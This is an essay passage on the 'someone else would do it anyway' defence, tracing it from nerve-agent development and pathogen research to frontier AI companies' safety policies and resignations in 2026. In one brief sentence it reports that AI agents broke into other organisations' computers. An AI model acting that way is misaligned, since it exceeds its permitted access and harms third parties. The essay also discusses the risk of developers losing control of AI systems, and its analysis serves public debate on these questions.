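IG Farben's chemists could expect that any army able to develop tabun would do so, and could do so lawfully. A chemist asked to develop a nerve agent today knows that the employer is either a criminal or a government breaking its treaty commitments. Some other chemists would still take the job, but fewer, and they would have to work in secret.

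### Adding the Novichoks

Western governments knew about the Soviet Novichok agents by the 1990s but did not ask to have them listed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), these governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new class of weapon. The German army had kept the tabun patents secret for a similar reason.

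The 2018 poisonings in Salisbury and the death that July of Dawn Sturgess made that silence harder to defend. Sturgess had sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia, which denies having made them, responded with its own five-part proposal. The OPCW's executive council backed the three countries' plan in January 2019 and rejected Russia's in February. Russia then objected, which sent both proposals to the full conference of members. In September Russia dropped the part that the OPCW's staff had found did not meet the criteria. The conference approved both proposals by consensus in November, and the first change to the convention's lists took effect in June 2020.

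Using a Novichok to kill people was already illegal under the general purpose criterion. Listing the agents also required members to declare facilities that work with them and to accept inspections. The listing came too late for the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet weapons scientists, the Novichoks originated. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute, and members do not have to declare a facility that they have already dismantled.

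### Schummer's complaint

Schummer objects that the convention leaves research on chemical weapons lawful. A member state may keep up to one metric ton of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes if it reports them. In 2015, 80 countries declared facilities of this general kind.

He overstates the problem. Only 23 of the 80 declarations involved the most restricted chemicals, so the total is a poor guide to how many countries study nerve agents. The convention also bans *developing* chemical weapons, so a government laboratory that looks for a better poison to use in war is breaking it. Letourneur, Binder and Dupont say, more narrowly and accurately, that the conventions do not directly address research. They note that in a 2004 resolution the Security Council asked states to pass laws against misuse by terrorists.

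Schummer is right that purpose is hard to prove in a laboratory, where quantities are small and chemists can say that they are studying an interesting structure or looking for a pesticide. The convention's exemption for protective work makes this worse because, as Forge argued, defensive work can also help an attacker. The British ministry's 1953 letter asking industry for toxic compounds in the name of protection would not openly break the convention today.

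### The Hague Ethical Guidelines

Schummer also complains that chemists' professional codes ignore weapons research. The only one he found that mentioned chemical weapons, the German Chemical Society's, condemned making them but not studying them.

In 2015 about thirty chemists from more than twenty countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines with the OPCW's support, as a set of principles for universities, companies and professional societies to build into their own codes. Under the guidelines, chemists should use their work to benefit people and the environment, learn about misuse and teach others about it, protect chemicals and equipment from theft, and report misuse to the authorities. Supervisors are also responsible for what their staff do. The guidelines carry no penalties of their own and do not forbid any particular line of research.

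Such a code can still change what a colleague is willing to do. If every firm had dropped very toxic compounds as readily as Fisons Pest Control did, Porton would have received fewer of them, and no firm would have had to wonder whether its restraint was pointless. The philosopher Seumas Miller calls this structure joint action in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid (2013), *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*. Each person acts on condition that the others do, to reach an end that none could reach alone.

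Miller does not think scientists can be left to police themselves, since thousands have worked on weapons of mass destruction. The duty to report also has a weakness, because the German army learned of tabun through a similar duty under a 1935 decree.

### What publication did for rivals

The paper published openly in 1932 gave Saunders a lead to follow, but not a nerve agent. The secrecy around the tabun patents had a much larger effect, because it meant the Allies prepared no specific defence against nerve agents before the war ended.

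Publishing a discovery helps both rivals and defenders catch up with its owner. If IG Farben had published tabun in 1937, Britain might have entered the war with the same weapon and a reason to prepare treatments for its victims. It is hard to say whether that would have been safer. Unlike secrecy, publication is also irreversible.

### The bird-flu papers

Biologists faced this choice in 2005, when the journal *Science* was about to print a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The US government consulted its new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which voted unanimously for publication. *Science*'s editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, cite this remark to show how little power the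 board had.

In November 2011 the board did object, recommending that *Science* and *Nature* leave out key details of the methods used in two studies of the H5N1 bird-flu virus. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with recorded infections.

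In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted a year. During the pause, the board reversed its recommendation after seeing revised papers and a fuller account of the research's benefits, and both journals published them. The altered viruses also turned out to be less deadly to ferrets than many people had feared.

Some scientists thought that leaving out the details was pointless, because Fouchier had already described the work at a conference and other flu laboratories had the skills to repeat it. Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, considers the general argument that if one scientist holds back, somebody else will soon produce the same knowledge. His best evidence against it is the pause, which delayed the research by up to a year even though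 any of the scientists could have left it. A delay of that length could give governments time to write new rules or prepare defences.

The pause shows that a group can slow research by agreement, but it is weaker evidence that one person can do so by refusing to do the work. No participant could have created the pause alone, although any one of them could have ended it.

Thomas Douglas adds that even slight delays may accumulate, because later discoveries build on earlier ones. That is possible, though such delays would also hold up vaccines, and other researchers may catch up. In his last reply, he appeals to complicity, which he compares with how many people think about their own carbon emissions.

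Defenders of the papers also said the experiments would raise awareness of the pandemic threat, help health officials spot dangerous strains and speed up the development of vaccines and drugs. Evans replies that a natural pandemic virus need not resemble the laboratory ones, and that the world could not make or distribute enough vaccine to take advantage of an early warning. He does see a good reason not to censor finished papers, since the World Health Organization's plans for pandemic flu rely on countries sharing information.

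After the dispute, the US government turned to earlier stages of research. In 2014 it paused funding for some flu and coronavirus experiments while it reviewed them, and in 2016 the board concluded that some studies should not be done at all. The board also admitted that the government had no authority to order cuts to a publication it did not own or control.

Evans and colleagues think governments should sometimes have the power to restrict a paper. Scientists seldom have access to secret intelligence about who might misuse their work, and their careers depend on publishing. But repressive governments also justify censorship by pointing to danger, so the three philosophers want outside checks on any agency with this power. An agency that weighed the costs and benefits by itself would be judging its own case, much as a scientist does when deciding whether to publish.

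### Ignoring how results will be used

Some scientists deny that they need to think about misuse. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Thomas Douglas uses the term "scientific isolationism" for this view that scientists may choose their projects without judging the likely uses of the results.

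He first compares scientific knowledge to weapons and to chemicals that criminals can turn into drugs. Most people think a company selling either ought to consider what its customers will do with it. Scientific knowledge also has good and bad uses, so anyone who wants to exempt it has to explain why.

One explanation is that knowledge is valuable in itself. Thomas Douglas replies, much as Heather Douglas replied to Bridgman, that if knowledge outranked everything else, governments should move money from hospitals and schools to laboratories. Another is that nobody can predict how people will use a discovery. Prediction is difficult, but a government deciding whether to sell arms to rebels in a civil war also faces great uncertainty, and few people think it may therefore ignore how the arms might be used.

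Thomas Douglas finds a division of moral labour more promising. A defence lawyer argues for the client and leaves justice to the court, and perhaps a scientist may likewise pursue the truth and leave misuse to regulators. This is efficient if regulators do their part, but many do not, since most ethics committees check how researchers treat their subjects and not how others might misuse the results. Even with good regulators, scientists would prevent some disasters by making a quick check when the risk was clear and severe. Douglas accepts at most that scientists may ignore misuse in the majority of cases, where nobody is worried about it.

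### The unilateralist's curse

When many people can each act in a way that affects everyone, the least cautious of them decides the outcome. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a dangerous virus, and most of them want to keep it secret. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

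The unilateralist's curse can lead to the publication of something that should be withheld, even when nearly every laboratory is careful. Suppose that publishing a result would be a mistake, and that each of ten laboratories independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With forty laboratories it is about 87 per cent. The claim that "somebody else will publish it anyway" may therefore be true.

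If nine competent groups with the same evidence have held back, a tenth that wants to publish has reason to suspect that its own estimate is too optimistic, so wanting to publish is not enough reason to go ahead. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement, for example by acting only if a majority would. With ten laboratories and the same 5 per cent error rate, a wrong majority would be extremely rare. The improvement shrinks if the errors are shared, as they might be among biologists whose careers all depend on publishing. But if every laboratory had a veto, the most nervous one could block useful work.

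Physicists faced the unilateralist's curse in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared a German atomic bomb and asked colleagues abroad to stop publishing measurements relevant to a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined, partly because the press had already reported related American work, and the plan collapsed. In 1940 American journals began sending such papers to a committee before printing them. This worked much better because one dissenting author could no longer decide for everybody.

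### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial microbe made entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise such a microbe, and that it could spread without natural enemies. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to support the attempt, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Some of the 38 had previously been interested in making mirror cells themselves.

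The proposal differs from the bird-flu pause because it came before anyone had done the work. The scientists thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody could yet say that a rival was about to finish, and there were no results to suppress. If funders refuse to pay for the work, they reduce the still small number of scientists who could do it in someone else's place. Researchers can also go on making individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines, so they give up relatively little.

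These advantages make it an easy test of coordinated restraint, but restraint will get harder as related research makes the last steps easier, because one optimistic laboratory could break the agreement. Scientists also disagree about whether a ban is justified yet. In September 2026, a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu said that no government had passed a law against the research.

### US policy in late 2026

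The United States has come closest to a ban, by withholding funding. On 28 July 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced the government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, calls it the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous "gain-of-function" research, experiments that give a microbe harmful new abilities (Salgado, 2026, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*).

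According to Huxiu, the policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of study, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or escape the immune system, the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus, and mirror life. It seems to cover all pathogens, while earlier rules applied to particular ones. Researchers and universities must identify risky projects and weigh their risks and benefits before applying for funding. An independent committee, rather than the funding agency, then reviews the projects. Offenders can lose their grants and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

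SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some supporters of stricter rules fear the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, told reporters that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. There is some evidence for their worries in how officials applied an earlier order. In 2025 they suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and those projects remain suspended. Much depends on the detailed guidance that the new policy told each agency to issue within 120 days, by late November.

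The independent committee is close to what some ethicists have recommended. In *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, published in the journal *Research Ethics*, Lev and Keren (2025) argue that scientists are prone to bias when weighing the risks of their own studies and should share the task with people better placed to judge. The same journal published *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* in 2026. In *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, also from 2026, Williams-Jones adds that responsibility should fall on whoever can notice a risk and act on it, whether a researcher, a funder or a university. In Britain, UKRI's *Biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026, refers applicants to national and World Health Organization guidance.

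The US policy reduces the number of willing substitutes only among researchers who need federal money. The government wants to regulate privately funded research as well, but Congress would have to pass a law. The policy also stops federal money from going to researchers in China and some other countries, but other governments can still pay for the banned work. A scientist whom the NIH turns down may therefore still be right that somebody else will do the experiment, at least until other large funders adopt similar rules.

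## The same argument in artificial intelligence, 2019–2026

### Hagendorff on "someone else will"

Researchers in machine learning, who build programs that learn from data, usually publish their results and often their code. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019), an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, asked when they should hold something back. He noted the popular argument that "someone else will" do the research if they don't, and gave two replies. First, people copy both good and bad behaviour, so a researcher who refuses a harmful project may lead others to refuse too. Second, great advances are not inevitable, so researchers can truthfully say only that others "might do it with a certain likelihood".

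The point about likelihood corrects the logic of the defence, but for much AI work the likelihood is high. The point about imitation is weaker. Some of the studies Hagendorff cites are about how solar panels spread from one household to the next. A household loses nothing when its neighbours install panels, but a company that abandons a product leaves the customers to its competitors, who may therefore do the opposite.

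Hagendorff's own examples include restraint that had little effect. OpenAI, an American AI company, feared that GPT-2, its program for writing convincing text, would be used for spam and disinformation, so it released a small version in February 2019 and the full one only in November. Meanwhile, other groups opened websites where anyone could generate text with similar programs, including one that wrote fake news on any topic. The developers of an app that turned photographs of women into fake nudes stopped selling it, but other sites went on offering it. Information is easy to copy, so withdrawing a program from sale restricts access less than withdrawing a chemical does.

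Hagendorff would limit only narrow applications such as fake video, and would leave basic research unrestricted because its methods serve many purposes. This distinction has become harder to make now that companies sell general-purpose models. Unlike IG Farben, which could drop tabun and keep its other insecticides, an AI developer cannot cleanly separate dangerous abilities from useful ones, because a model that can find software flaws to repair them can also find flaws for a thief to exploit.

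### A warning about drug-discovery software

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* warning that drug-discovery software could be used to design toxic agents. A Swiss government laboratory had invited them to speak about misuse, and they realised they had hardly considered it in their own work. They published to make other drug designers consider it too. They withheld the compounds their software had proposed and asked for more control over who can use such tools.

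Urbina and colleagues accepted the premise of the replaceability defence, that other people could do what they had done. They treated it as a reason to warn people and restrict access, whereas people who use the defence treat it as a reason to carry on.

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023), Grinbaum and Adomaitis compared the debate that included the warning with the debate about bioterrorism after the American anthrax attacks of 2001. They proposed applying the rules for dangerous biological research to language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly because the models were becoming cheap to reproduce.

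A published warning can also give somebody the idea. Lange and von Krueger's few lines about poisoning gave Saunders a lead in 1941. The 2022 warning probably added less danger, since every government already knew about nerve agents and the warning did not name new ones.

### The case for being at the front

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, rely on a form of "better me than somebody worse". They argue that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does. They say that because some developers are careless, the careful ones should stay at the front, where they can study the newest models and influence standards and laws.

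Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, has argued that if responsible developers paused while less careful ones carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic holds that some safety commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind.

OpenAI makes a similar argument. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "collective action among frontier labs" together with government measures to control the pace of development.

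Some evidence suggests that a careful leader can influence the others. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own 2023 policy, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require such policies by law. Anthropic also concedes that its policy did not produce the agreement about risks it had hoped for, and that governments moved slowly.

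Staff who defend this strategy add that many rivals do not want to slow down, and would welcome Anthropic's departure because it would improve their chances of winning and make recruiting easier. That would answer the claim that one company's exit would calm the race, but it does not show that the company's presence has no effect on its rivals' speed. Each strong new model gives competitors a reason to hurry, so a company that stays at the front to restrain the race also speeds it up.

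### Clauses that depend on competitors

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take before they train or release a dangerous model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some of these precautions depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's 2023 policy matched each level of capability with a set of safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do "regardless of what others do" from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations, and promises to follow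 them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic gave practical reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer rule out danger, but passing them did not prove that a model was dangerous. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and newer models were available by the time such trials ended. The company also cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that nobody could yet achieve the highest level of security against theft by states.

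City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee replied that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. A critic commenting on the same piece answered that the earlier policy had read as unconditional, and that Anthropic staff had not described it otherwise in conversation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

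Whoever is right about the old wording, the change weakens Anthropic's case for being among the leading AI developers. The written promise to pause was the clearest evidence the company had offered that it would hold back even to its own disadvantage. The new policy does commit it to publishing a risk report every three to six months, which would at least let outsiders see which precautions it had decided to do without.

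OpenAI added its clause to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. One requirement in the *Preparedness Framework* is that OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a model with "High" capability before releasing it. Before relaxing a requirement, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

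In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. After its AI agents broke into other organisations' computers that summer, the company began to write stricter rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes writing an argument that a training run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage. It was therefore willing, at least briefly, to hold back without waiting for its rivals.

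Anthropic's clause says it will strengthen its safeguards if other developers do, while OpenAI's allows it to loosen its safeguards if others do. If every developer adopted Anthropic's clause and could check on the others, they could all move to the stricter rules together. OpenAI's clause creates a mild version of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least careful developer can lower the standard for everybody else. That developer can lower it only to slightly above its own, because OpenAI has to stay more protective.

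OpenAI's condition about "overall risk" also turns the replaceability defence into a company rule, since it depends on how much harm the company would add to what a rival is already causing. The defence is stronger if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, because a second source then adds less harm. But if the danger is that a developer loses control of its own system, each system brings its own chance of disaster. Two developers that each run an independent 5 per cent risk together create a 9.75 per cent risk, so the second adds 4.75 points and the defence excuses almost none of its risk.

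### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He resigned publicly in September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. Those at Anthropic had, he wrote, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

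Coxon did not deny that the race was real, or claim that his leaving would stop it. He thought that a private company should not make such a gamble unless it was extraordinarily confident that there was no better option. He also thought that agreements between American companies to slow down had become more feasible since the summer's break-ins, but that a global agreement would be harder and might need a temporary ban on making models more capable.

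Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest. The timing makes it hard to dismiss his resignation as self-interested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would lead to cut corners later, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing on. People who want to continue have a motive to see their competitors as a threat.

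Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic replied publicly, and neither contradicted him on the danger. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more intelligent than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that existing methods only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Anthropic had not responded to the resignation when TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* appeared.

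Those replies are honest, but they explain why the companies continue more than they justify it. They also rule out the defence Schrader had in 1936, that he had not foreseen a weapon. Hubinger and Marks have described the danger in writing, so anyone who shares their beliefs and works on these models can no longer claim not to have known about it, and has to argue that the risk is reasonable.

Coxon's departure also had side effects of the kind Glover called spirals. His post drew more than 115 million views. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, decided to explain his own departure sooner because of Coxon. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argued that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. Some people in the industry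 already supported slowing down. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow the automation of AI research, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that he favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to reduce the pace.

### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, told the UN Security Council in September that the companies "say they are locked in a race" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). On 8 October, his open letter to researchers, *Bengio* (2026), urged anyone who truly put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

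Bengio rejected two forms of the argument. One holds that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China does, and the other that each American company must get there before the rest because only it will use the technology morally. He rejected both because no country or company is prepared to build such AI safely. If that is true, it matters less who comes first, because a careful developer that loses control of its system does the same damage as a careless one. The companies' claims also contradict one another, since they cannot all be the most responsible, although several of them could still be better than some reckless outsider.

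He admitted that for years he had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time, which he now called "motivated reasoning". He accepted that people have "real reasons to continue", above all the information and resources available to insiders.

This is the best argument for staying, but it applies to some jobs much better than others. A safety researcher who can examine an unreleased model, and perhaps delay it, has an opportunity that outsiders lack. An engineer who makes training faster mostly makes the danger arrive sooner. Bengio thinks even safety work inside the companies may not help enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. An insider could answer that if the most cautious people leave, less cautious ones will replace them. The older chemist makes the same argument to George, and in both cases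 it needs evidence that the person who stays is actually restraining the work.

Bengio also has an interest in the matter, because he runs LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit the people he is addressing. This does not make his argument wrong, and in one respect it strengthens it. Glover counted the lack of other useful work among the conditions for accepting a weapons job, and LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million, can offer such work to at least some researchers.

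### Three months behind

People who say that AI is coming anyway often point to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these trail the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. For each open model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of many tests.

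On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and the gap grew by a day every day after that. Release-day figures therefore make followers look closer than they usually are.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average at four months since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones probably measure the gap more accurately. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

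A lag of about three months shows that withholding a model's weights does not keep its abilities out of other hands for long. Governments and companies that need to prepare for a dangerous ability should plan on having months to do so. The lag also shows that no single developer has a monopoly like the one Germany had on tabun.

The lag measures how fast a follower moves with somebody ahead, so it does not show that the technology would have arrived three months later without the leaders. Followers know from the leaders that a result is possible, and they can read the papers and test the finished product. Some may also train their models on the answers of the leader's models, a practice called distillation. American companies accuse Chinese ones of relying on it.

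The extent of that reliance is in dispute. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports Moonshot's reply that an earlier Kimi model owed its progress to original design. It adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had tightened their defences against copying. That is fair evidence against the claim that Chinese developers only copy, but it doesn't rule out other ways of learning from a leader.

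If a follower needs three months to match a leader but would need two years to develop the same ability alone, the leader has brought it forward by two years. The formula for added years should therefore use two years, not three months. Similarly, how quickly Porton understood the captured German shells in 1945 does not show how soon British chemists would have found tabun on their own.

The open-weight lag is also the wrong figure for someone deciding whether to leave one company, because if a company such as Anthropic shut down, its closed-model rivals would fill the gap first. Those companies are close together. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in September 2026, and Google followed in October. One company's exit might therefore delay AI very little. If all the frontier companies slowed down together, the followers would lose the models they learn from, and the delay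 could be much longer than three months.

### How far the nerve-agent case fits

Schrader had no known rival in 1936, so he was hard to replace. An AI researcher in 2026 has many, so "somebody else would have done it" is much more likely to be true of one engineer or even one company. But only a handful of companies lead the field, and they can agree on a limit more easily than forty laboratories could and watch one another more closely.

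Because Germany kept tabun secret, it was the only country working on it for years. AI companies, by contrast, make their money by selling access to their models, so rivals can study each advance within days of its release. But the companies still keep some of their work secret. OpenAI said in September that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, and outsiders cannot judge how replaceable such work is.

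AI products also have beneficial uses. Tabun was useful only as a weapon, so delaying it would have harmed nobody. Delaying AI would also delay advances in medicine and science, and any calculation of the benefit of delay has to subtract them. In this respect AI is closer to parathion than to tabun, because parathion helped feed people but also poisoned some.

The two cases differ most over compulsion. Schrader and IG Farben worked under a dictatorship and its 1935 reporting decree, whereas nobody orders an American AI researcher to improve a model. Coxon gave up some shares, and Benton had another job to go to. Their employers are under pressure from investors, as IG Farben was from its shareholders, and can still cite competition as a defence, but they cannot claim that the state made them do the work. TNW reports that the American government has even intervened in the other direction,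 with the White House forcing Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026.

The harm also differs, since tabun killed prisoners at Dyhernfurth, whereas the catastrophe that Coxon and Bengio fear has not happened and may never happen. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. Such figures rest more on judgement than on data, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt them. Someone who accepts them, however, cannot dismiss a delay as "only a little later". If the methods for controlling these systems are not ready, as Marks says, even a few months could matter a great deal, provided that researchers used the time to make the systems safer.
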